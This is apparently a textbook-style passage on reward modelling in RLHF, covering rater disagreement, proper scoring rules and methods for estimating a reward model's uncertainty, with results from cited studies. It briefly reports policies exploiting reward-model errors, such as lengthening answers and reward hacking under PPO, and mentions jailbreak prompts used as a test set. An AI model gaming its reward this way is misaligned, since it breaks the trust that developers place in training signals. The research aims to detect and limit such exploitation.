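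The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the developers of Llama 3 removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale, and that the most common practice is still to reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

Soft labels record how many raters prefer a response but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students on low incomes. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes a response one point worse for 80% of users and ten points better for the other 20%. Mentioning it improves the response by 1.2 points on average, but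 80% of users prefer a response without it, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores that response 1.39 points higher.

The researchers proved a general version of this. With unlimited comparisons among all the alternatives, the standard method ranks each response by its average chance of beating another one, a voting rule called the Borda count. They also proved that no method using comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average benefit. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the poorer students, but the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

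Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which stand for the average and the spread of the scores that different raters would give. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the loss is again cross-entropy. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, 92% of raters should prefer A. If both standard deviations are 2, only 64% should. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, so it gives no warning that a response is unlike anything in the training set.

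One test of the method used an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not indicate which half a pair came from. The measure r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, with the rest coming from the spread of scores within each response. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for one trained on both. The lower value for the combined data revealed that the raters had followed two standards.

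The spread also helped with jailbreaks, prompts worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of distributional preference learning predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores. It ranked the harmful answer higher for 32% of the prompts when it used the mean of each answer's predicted scores, and for 13% when it used the first percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way.

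Ordinary disagreement was harder to detect than the spread in this dataset, which combined two clearly different standards. On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could separate pairs on which raters strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair with agreement, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 when a small reward gap counted as a sign of disagreement. The mean-and-variance model with Siththaranjan's loss scored 0.55 and 0.57, but it predicted preferences on MultiPref with 53% accuracy, compared with 65% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same verdicts.

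Zhang and colleagues improved on this by also training on ties and strength of preference. Their model treats a difference in perceived reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It also allows for raters scoring similar responses similarly, since a harsh rater may score both answers low without changing their order. Scores for detecting disagreement rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and accuracy returned to the level of standard models. These scores are still too low to predict reliably whether raters would disagree on a particular pair.

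### Why comparisons leave the variance open

Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because no number of comparisons can determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. If one response has a mean of 1, the other a mean of 0, and both standard deviations are 1, raters prefer the first 76% of the time. If all four numbers are multiplied by ten, the probability is still 76%. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all preference probabilities unchanged.

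Since raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could differ between prompts. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show that raters disagree more about condolence letters than about recipes. The only link between the two kinds of prompt is the network's tendency to treat similar inputs similarly. The strength categories in Zhang's model do help, because their cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 points fix a scale, provided that "slightly better" means about the same to every rater.

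Fang and colleagues fix the scale with judgements of single responses, which they call anchors. Each anchor records whether a response passes a low quality threshold and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, raters' scores for a response are normally distributed, and 84% of raters place it above 0 and 50% above 1. The mean is then 1, because half the scores lie above it. The standard deviation is also 1, because 84% of values in a normal distribution lie above the point one standard deviation below the mean. If only 69% of raters had placed the response above 0, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. Two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for the mean and standard deviation. With only one threshold, many combinations of the two would fit the judgements.

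The training loss is a loss on soft labels made from the raters' votes, plus 0.1 times the anchors' cross-entropy. In simulations with known means and spreads, the method recovered both. For real data, the researchers did not ask people to judge single responses. Instead, they took the anchors from an existing reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) or from LLM judges (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table shows the results for reward models with 8 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref and tested on two preference benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score, which measures the quality of a model's probabilities, is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for a model that always answers 50%.

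| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 0.244 | 59.9% | 0.275 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 0.203 | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 0.178 | 60.9% | 0.233 |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 0.151 | 61.3% | 0.228 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 0.158 | 61.0% | 0.230 |

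The anchors raised accuracy by nearly five points on RewardBench but by less than half a point on PPE-P. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, also trained on MultiPref, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 58.2% on PPE-P, below the 59.3% of the plain Bradley-Terry model with soft labels. Fang and colleagues also used their 3-billion-parameter reward models for best-of-n sampling and PPO. A separate gold reward model scored the responses higher when the reward model had used anchors. Under PPO, the mean-and-variance model without anchors soon led to reward hacking.

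These gains may come mostly from copying a better judge rather than from fixing the variance. Used alone, the graders that supplied the anchors score 93.1% (Skywork), 86.1% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 81.7% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) on RewardBench. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same anchors would test this explanation, but the researchers did not include one. The proof also assumes that each anchor comes from the same spread of opinion as the comparisons. A single score from one grader has no spread, so the standard deviation fitted to it may partly reflect how hard that grader is to imitate. Anchors from several people per response would match the theory much better.

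### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

A developer can take stated confidence at face value only if raters are calibrated. Pavlovic and colleagues cite research showing that people are poor at estimating their own uncertainty numerically. People show little general overconfidence on questions with two possible answers, but a great deal when they must give a range for an unknown number. This is mildly encouraging for pairwise comparisons, although a question about taste has no correct answer to check against.

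Coarse ratings carry some information. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs they had rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of those rated "slightly better" and 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better / unsure". Raters also agreed with one another more often on pairs with a clear difference. A higher rating therefore makes a verdict easier to predict, but this is evidence of agreement rather than correctness. Raters of the warfarin pair would agree just as well if they all trusted the same confident but wrong answer.

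Careless rating also makes disagreement harder to interpret. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of careful raters would prefer A, then A wins a share ηp + (1 − η)/2 of the verdicts. A 60% majority can therefore come from careful raters who split 60 to 40, or from raters who would all prefer A if they paid attention but who do so on only one pair in five. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases, so the reward model learns the same gap between the two responses.

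Checking raters against an expert works badly when opinions are nearly evenly split. If careful people split 60 to 40 on every pair, a careful rater matches a careful expert 52% of the time, while a rater who always guesses matches 50% of the time. Researchers calculated that for three of four real datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater. They propose showing some pairs twice instead. If a careful rater repeats the same verdict 95% of the time, one who is careful on only 80% of pairs repeats it 86% of the time, which is a much larger difference. However, a rater can pass this test by always picking the longer response without reading either one, and it will also fail raters who honestly waver between the two.

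Developers can also pay a bonus for correct answers to hidden test questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of test question with 90 online raters: ordinary-looking pairs on which a reward model was very certain, and questions containing an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking pairs were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones. If the bonus depends on reaching a pass mark, raters can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. With n test questions, the developer's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) under a pass mark, but as 1/n if pay rises in proportion to the score.

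Test questions of this kind are designed to have clear answers, so they can show whether a rater is paying attention but not whether her "60% sure" on a hard pair is accurate.

AI raters can also be as decisive when people disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge pairs from MultiPref, and it named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and 76.0% of those on which people strongly preferred opposite responses. This measures the judge's choices rather than any confidence it stated, but a developer who turned those choices into labels of 1.0 would lose the information that people disagreed.

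Probabilities calculated from a reward model's scores are more informative, at least at the extremes. In the golden-question study, the Skywork reward model matched human verdicts more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets on the tenth of pairs where its confidence was highest. A model's label probabilities can still fail to reflect what people find ambiguous. When Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to relabel digit images whose label probabilities came from a neural network, the most likely digit changed for about a third of the images, compared with about 3% for ordinary handwritten digits.

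### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule charges a forecaster according to the stated probability and what then happened. It is proper if stating one's true belief gives the lowest expected charge. The Brier score for a yes-or-no outcome is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster's true belief is p, the expected charge is

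p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared difference is smallest when q equals p. A rater who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and y would reward exaggeration, because the rater would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

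The Brier score can also show when a reward model is accurate but poorly calibrated. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the Skywork grader had the highest accuracy on PPE-P of the three anchor sources, at 66.5%, but its Brier score was 0.252, slightly worse than always answering 50%. It would have scored about 0.223 if it had assigned 66.5% to its preferred response in every pair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less accurate, at 59.3%, but had a better Brier score of 0.229.

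To pay raters this way, a developer has to choose which event the raters forecast. If they forecast a pharmacist's later verdict, an honest answer shows how sure they are. They could instead forecast the verdict of another randomly chosen rater, but then an honest answer shows how much agreement they expect, and a rater who is certain that the majority is wrong should give a low number. The developer has to ask separately how much better one response is, because a rater can be certain that a response is better by only a tiny amount. The incentive is also weak when raters report a number close to what they believe. If the bonus is one dollar minus the Brier charge in dollars, a rater who believes 70% and says 80% loses one cent on average, which may be too little to justify the time spent thinking about the difference.

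## How a reward model estimates its own uncertainty

Raters can state their confidence only about responses they have read, and during training the policy produces far more responses than anyone could read. The reward model therefore has to indicate when its own scores are unreliable. A single score doesn't show this, and neither does the spread predicted by a mean-and-variance model, because that spread describes disagreement between raters.

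Many settings of a network's weights fit the training comparisons about equally well, and most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty rely on this. These settings give similar scores to familiar responses but can give very different scores to unfamiliar ones. A developer who has several such settings, or a mathematical description of their range, can measure how widely the scores for a new response vary.

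### Ensembles of models, heads and adapters

The most direct method is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. Some developers also give each model its own random sample of the comparisons. Every model then scores each new response, and the mean serves as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. If five models give 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.2, the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.16. Scores of 0.2, 4.1, 1.5, 3.3 and 0.9 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.64.

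Five full models take five times as much compute to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, give the size of a reward model with 2 billion parameters as 9.3 gigabytes, and of ten such models as about 90 gigabytes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, used three separate models of 7 billion parameters for best-of-n sampling, but could not run PPO with them because all three would have had to be in memory during training.

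Some ensembles save compute and storage by sharing most of the network. Banerjee and colleagues trained one full reward model, froze it and attached ten linear heads, each of which turns the 2,048 numbers from the network's last layer into a score. Together the heads have only 20,480 trainable weights, and the ensemble takes up about as much disk space as a single model. Training the full model took 51 hours on four graphics processors, and training the heads took another seven.

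Fitting a linear reward head to comparisons on frozen features is a logistic regression, so fully trained heads agree wherever the data determine the answer. But if no training pair differs in some feature, training leaves each head's weight on that feature at its random starting value. The heads then give different scores to responses in which that feature is prominent, as a developer wants. Heads that stop training early also disagree about well-covered features, which exaggerates the uncertainty there. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, trained their heads for half a pass through the data.

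The heads share the same features, so they can differ only in how they use them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each member also change the features slightly. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The ensemble stores one network plus a small adapter and head per member, but each response must still pass through the network once per member. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone did badly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so they first trained the whole network on one set of comparisons and then trained the adapters on another.

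Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found the uncertainty estimates of plain LoRA ensembles unsatisfactory and attributed this to members being too similar. To make the members more diverse, they stack the members' A matrices and encourage a high ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values) to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and about 1.41 if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

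Adapters with different rows respond to different features, but they may still make the same mistakes. Zhai and colleagues also apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the ensemble members' average score, so two members' scores could drift apart in opposite directions, even on the training pairs, without raising that loss. Giving each member its own loss avoids this.

### Dropout at scoring time

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, the same response gets a slightly different score on each pass, and the standard deviation of the scores over, say, 20 passes serves as the uncertainty estimate. The method needs only one set of trained weights.

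In *RewardUQ*, a comparison of uncertainty methods, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) tested a version based on DPO, in which the policy's own probabilities define the reward. They applied dropout just before the layer that outputs word probabilities, so the rest of the network needs to run only once per response. Each of 20 random masks gives a different probability for the response, and so a different reward.

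Dropout's weakness is that its spread doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. Suppose a linear head adds two contributions, 3 and −1. If dropout removes each with a probability of 10% and scales up the rest to compensate, the score averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.05. That result is the same whether the developer fitted the head's weights to a hundred comparisons or a million. More data can change the spread only by changing the weights. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

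### A Bayesian linear head in two dimensions

A Bayesian linear head calculates the range of plausible weights instead of sampling it. The network turns each response into a feature vector z, and the score is θᵀz, where θ is the head's vector of weights. Before seeing any comparisons, the method assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/κ. After ordinary training, it approximates the remaining range of plausible weights by a normal distribution centred on the trained ones (the Laplace approximation). The matrix H describes how tightly the data hold the weights in place:

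H = κI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, with z⁺ for the preferred response and z⁻ for the other. The factor w is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the head gives to the verdict. The uncertainty about a new response is

u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

Suppose there are only two features, clarity and use of case law. In 399 training pairs the responses differ by one unit in clarity alone, and in 3 pairs they differ by one unit in case law alone. With κ = 1 and, for simplicity, w = 1, H has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has 0.0025 and 0.25 on the diagonal.

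| New response (clarity, case law) | Calculation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | √0.0025 | 0.05 |
| (0, 1) | √0.25 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | √(0.0025 + 0.25) | 0.50 |
| (0, 3) | √(9 × 0.25) | 1.50 |

Case law is the rarely seen feature, and its uncertainty of 0.50 is ten times the 0.05 for clarity, which is well covered. A response that relies more heavily on case law is even more uncertain. Twelve more comparisons about case law would halve its uncertainty to 0.25, but the same number about clarity would barely change the 0.05.

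The method can also detect features that the data never separated. Suppose the two features are length and accuracy, and the better response in each of 100 training pairs was one unit higher in both. H is then 101 on the diagonal and 100 off it, and the trained head gives the two features equal weight. A good answer with features (1.5, 1.5) and a padded one with features (3, 0) get the same score, but their uncertainties are 0.15 and 2.13. The padded answer's uncertainty is higher because length and accuracy always differed by the same amount in the training pairs, so the data can't show which one made a response better. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers exploits this kind of scoring error.

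A Bayesian head can flag a padded answer as uncertain only if the network represents length and accuracy as separate features. If the network merged them into one number, the padded answer would look like the good one and get the same low uncertainty. The head measures uncertainty about how to weigh the features and treats the features themselves as fixed.

For a feature that never varied in training, the uncertainty also depends entirely on κ. One unit of such a feature contributes 1/√κ, which is 3.2 for κ = 0.1 and 32 for κ = 0.001, the largest and smallest values that Yang, Stante and colleagues tried. They also set w to 1 throughout, as in the example, because the correct weights change whenever the head does, and the whole sum then needs recalculating. The correct w is at most 0.25, and only 0.045 at a reward gap of 3, so the shortcut makes the data look more informative than they are.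 If the head were undecided about every pair in the first example, the correct weights would give uncertainties of 0.10 for clarity and 0.76 for case law, instead of 0.05 and 0.50.

A Bayesian head adds little computation. With 2,048 features, H has 4.2 million entries, and the extra work per response is tiny next to a pass through a network with billions of parameters. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to LoRA adapters, so that the uncertainty covers changes to the features too. The derivatives of the score with respect to the adapter's weights replace z, which makes H much larger, so it has to be approximated. Even so, on language tasks unrelated to reward modelling, the method in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) needed only 1.23 times the training time of an ordinary adapter and almost exactly the same memory.

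### Quantile heads

Quantile heads also produce a range of scores, but each score predicts a different quantile of the ratings. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of the ratings fall below. To predict quantile τ, a head minimises an asymmetric loss, which is τ times the error when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ times the error when it is too high. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by τ per point for every rating above it and increases the loss by 1 − τ per point for every rating below it. These changes balance when a share τ of the ratings lies below the prediction.

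Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained linear heads on a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each head predicts one quantile of the rating for one attribute, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. With 19 attributes and 19 quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95, there are 361 heads. Training them takes little compute because the frozen network processes each training response only once, but it requires ratings of single responses, which comparisons do not provide. Another small network takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each attribute. The final value at each quantile is the weighted average of the attributes' values at that quantile.

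This averaging can hide a conflict between attributes. If every rating of a response is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the two count equally, every quantile of the final score is 0.5, so the score appears to have no spread.

On RewardBench, Dorka's model scored 91.2, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its frozen network. But ArmoRM, an earlier model of the same size that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8, so most of the improvement probably comes from the attribute ratings rather than the quantiles. Dorka describes the spread as aleatoric, so it can't be used to detect unfamiliar responses, and the same is true of the spread of a mean-and-variance model.

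### The constant that comparisons leave free

A further problem with ensembles that learn from comparisons is that each member can add a different constant to all its scores for a prompt, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Here are three members' scores for two responses to one prompt, before and after subtracting each member's average.

| | A | B | Gap | A, centred | B, centred |
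|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Member 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Member 3 | −3 | −4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every member scores A higher by the same margin, but the standard deviation of the raw scores is 5. In an ensemble of linear heads, the constant offsets between members' scores come from features that depend only on the prompt. These features are the same for both responses in a pair, so they cancel in every comparison, and the heads' weights on them stay at their random starting values.

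An artefact of this size would hide real differences in uncertainty. Suppose the members' constants have a standard deviation of 5, and that their real disagreement, independent of the constants, is 0 for a familiar response and 1 for an unfamiliar one. The raw standard deviations are then 5 and √(25 + 1), or 5.1. A developer looking at these numbers would treat the two responses as almost equally uncertain. The constants also make the lowest or median score in an ensemble meaningless, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*

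Their remedy is to add a small penalty to the loss for each training pair:

η · (r(A) + r(B))².

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so shifting both by the same constant can reduce the penalty without changing the loss. For a pair scored 7 and 6, subtracting 6.5 from both brings the penalty to zero and leaves the gap at 1. Every ensemble member trained this way centres its scores near zero. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the centring may be less exact on new ones. When the policy produces several responses to the same prompt, as in best-of-n sampling or GRPO, a developer can also subtract each member's average score over those responses before calculating the spread across members.

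Banerjee and colleagues used no such penalty. Across four sets of test prompts, the variance of their ten heads' scores for a response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about two points. They then calculated the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which cancels any constant a head adds to both scores. This variance was also substantial, so the heads did disagree about preferences, but constants may still have inflated the raw variances that the researchers later used in training.

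The Bayesian head has a version of the same problem. Features that depend only on the prompt add nothing to H, so they contribute their full prior uncertainty to every response. Subtracting the average feature vector of several responses to the same prompt removes this contribution.

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

Researchers usually tested only one of these methods at a time. *RewardUQ* compares four under the same conditions: an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads, an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 masks, and the Bayesian linear head. Both ensembles use the centring penalty and an additional term that keeps each member's weights close to their random starting values, so that the members still disagree where there is little data.

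The reward models were built from Qwen3 general language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because these methods take a lot of compute. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested all the models on RewardBench.

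Each method gives every response an interval, which is its score plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A prediction is confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. For example, scores of 2.0 and 0.8 with a margin of 0.5 each give intervals from 1.5 to 2.5 and from 0.3 to 1.3, so the prediction is confident. With margins of 0.7, the intervals would overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all test pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A good method has a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate.

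The researchers combine the two rates into a ranking score. If a is the model's accuracy, CT the confident-true rate and CF the confident-false rate, the score is

CT / (a + 0.2 · (1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2 · a).

This formula gives a lot of credit for accuracy. The table applies it to a hypothetical reward model that ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, first with useful intervals and then with intervals of zero width.

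| | Confident, right | Unconfident, right | Confident, wrong | Unconfident, wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful intervals | 40 | 40 | 5 | 15 | 0.34 |
| Zero-width intervals | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |

With useful intervals, half of the correct predictions are confident, compared with only a quarter of the wrong ones. Yet the version with no uncertainty estimate ranks higher. To guard against this, the researchers chose only among settings that met calibration limits, but a difference in ranking score alone does not show that one method's uncertainty estimates are better.

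The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the neural-network heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty. Models that started from Skywork were more accurate and had higher confident-true rates than those that started from general Qwen3 models. Methods that keep the network frozen gained the most from starting with Skywork, but on general Qwen3 models they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adapt the network to the task. The researchers conclude that most earlier work, which started from general language models, would have done better with a model already trained to predict rewards. Part of Skywork's advantage in confident-true rate comes from its higher accuracy, which raises that rate even if the uncertainty estimates are no better.

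Ranking scores flattened as model size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models. The confident-true rate rose faster with size than the confident-false rate fell.

Calibration was mostly good. The expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their predicted probability and averages the difference between that probability and the observed frequency, generally stayed below 0.10. A similar measure for the intervals typically stayed below 0.04, with one sharp rise for the neural-network heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The interval measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds, so a method could get a perfect result by making every interval very wide. A low value is therefore informative only alongside a high confident-true rate.

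The overlap test also treats the two responses' errors as unrelated. In the earlier example with clarity and case law, suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each has an uncertainty of about 0.50, almost all of it about case law. Because both responses use case law equally, that part cancels when they are compared, and the uncertainty about the gap is only 0.05. *RewardUQ* sets the margin for the Bayesian head at half the uncertainty, so the intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds 0.5. A gap of 0.3 would count as unconfident even though it is six times its own uncertainty. The uncertainty of the gap is more useful for choosing between responses to one prompt.

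*RewardUQ* deliberately did not test its estimates in reinforcement learning, because the many other influences on training could obscure the quality of the estimates. The survey by Zhang and colleagues identifies this as a general gap. Benchmarks of uncertainty mostly test whether the estimates predict a model's errors, and rarely whether using them improves the outcome.

### An early negative result and what has changed since

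The first careful test of ensembles of language reward models was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built the ensembles from language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained them on people's comparisons of summaries. Each member of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model with its own new random output layer, and trained on its own random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice.

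They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. With a budget of 4,096 labels, labelling the pairs with the most disagreement did not teach the reward model more than labelling random pairs, as it should have if disagreement identifies what the model has yet to learn.

To find out why, they trained another reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained the ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate exactly how wrong each prediction was. The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. If both quantities were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the comparison with more disagreement also had the larger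 error in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same ensembles' average probabilities were well calibrated, but disagreement among the members was a poor guide to the ensembles' errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models.

Eisenstein and colleagues later pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run. This supports the suspicion that sharing a pretrained model limits an ensemble's variety, though even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. Pretraining several large models is too expensive for most developers, and much of the later work instead varies adapters and heads or uses them to estimate uncertainty. Developers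 can also now start from models already trained to predict rewards from millions of comparisons, which Gleave and Irving could not.

It is still unclear how much the link between disagreement and error has improved. *RewardUQ* uses newer and larger models, but its test pairs have only a recorded winner, so it can count confident mistakes but cannot measure, as Gleave and Irving did, how far each probability was from the truth. Repeating their experiment with a Skywork starting model would answer the question directly.

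### Held-out comparisons and a trained policy's responses

Uncertainty estimates that are well calibrated on held-out comparisons can still be wrong for the responses that training selects. Selection alone can cause this, even when all the responses come from the starting model, before training has changed the policy. In the earlier example of best-of-n sampling, quality and scoring error are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1. An interval of 1.96 points either side of the score contains the true quality of 95% of randomly chosen responses, so it is perfectly calibrated for them. The same interval contains the true quality only about 81% of the time for the highest-scoring of 16 responses, and about 33% of the time for the highest-scoring of 1,000.

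Reinforcement learning also produces new kinds of responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained groups of 25 reward models, each group on one task at one model size. Within each group, accuracy on held-out data varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points or less. Yet on two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses best out of 16 more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged, especially when the KL penalty was small. An uncertainty estimate should rise in this situation, as the disagreement did, but held-out comparisons don't measure whether the disagreement rises as fast as the error.

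The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong score because the right score changes with the policy. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning by the probability of reaching a correct answer from there. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) divides their error into two parts. The first is the error in estimating the success rate of the policy that generated the training data, and the second is the difference between that policy's success rate and the current policy's. If the old policy succeeded from a certain step 60% of the time and the new one succeeds 90% of the time, every member of an ensemble could correctly learn 60%, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty about a score that is 30 points too low.

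A response's distance from the training data is not a reliable guide to whether the reward model's score is safe to use. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies trained by DPO with a higher β gave responses that were closer to the average of the reward model's training data, as measured by the reward model's internal features, but the ensemble's uncertainty about those responses rose with every increase in β. A developer would have concluded from the distances that the scores were becoming safer to use, and from the ensemble that they were becoming less safe. To find out which was right, the developer would need new verdicts on the trained policy's own responses, and would have to collect more as the policy changed.

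## The argument for lowering uncertain rewards

Suppose a reward model scores one response at 1.0 with almost no uncertainty and another at 1.1, but the second response's true reward is equally likely to be 3.0 or −0.8. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) motivates pessimism with a similar pair and calls choosing the more certain option "more reasonable". Yet the average of 3.0 and −0.8 is 1.1, so over many such independent choices, a policy would get a higher total reward by always taking the uncertain response.

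Uncertainty alone is no reason to lower a reward, even with a KL penalty. The penalty depends on distance from the starting model and not on the true rewards, so averaging the objective over the possible rewards replaces each one with its mean. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that planning for the expected reward throws away everything learned about the spread. Hahami and colleagues even derive a Bayesian version of the training objective in which uncertainty raises a response's reward, and they get a lower reward only by adding a concern for the worst case.

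### Terrain missing from the reward

*Inverse Reward Design* makes an early case for caution, using the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward for dirt, grass and the target, the only terrain she expects. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward gives an arbitrary value, so it may drive straight through if it follows the reward literally.

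Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the reward Alice intended. They assume that she was more likely to write a reward if it produced good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(c · V),

where V is the intended reward that a robot would earn in that environment by following the written one, and c measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every reward she might have intended. Her environment contained no lava, so two intended rewards that differ only on lava have the same V. Her written reward is no evidence about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

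The robot draws several possible rewards from this distribution and takes the path with the highest worst-case score across the draws. Suppose each dirt cell subtracts one point and a lava cell is worth −10, 0 and +10 points in the different draws.

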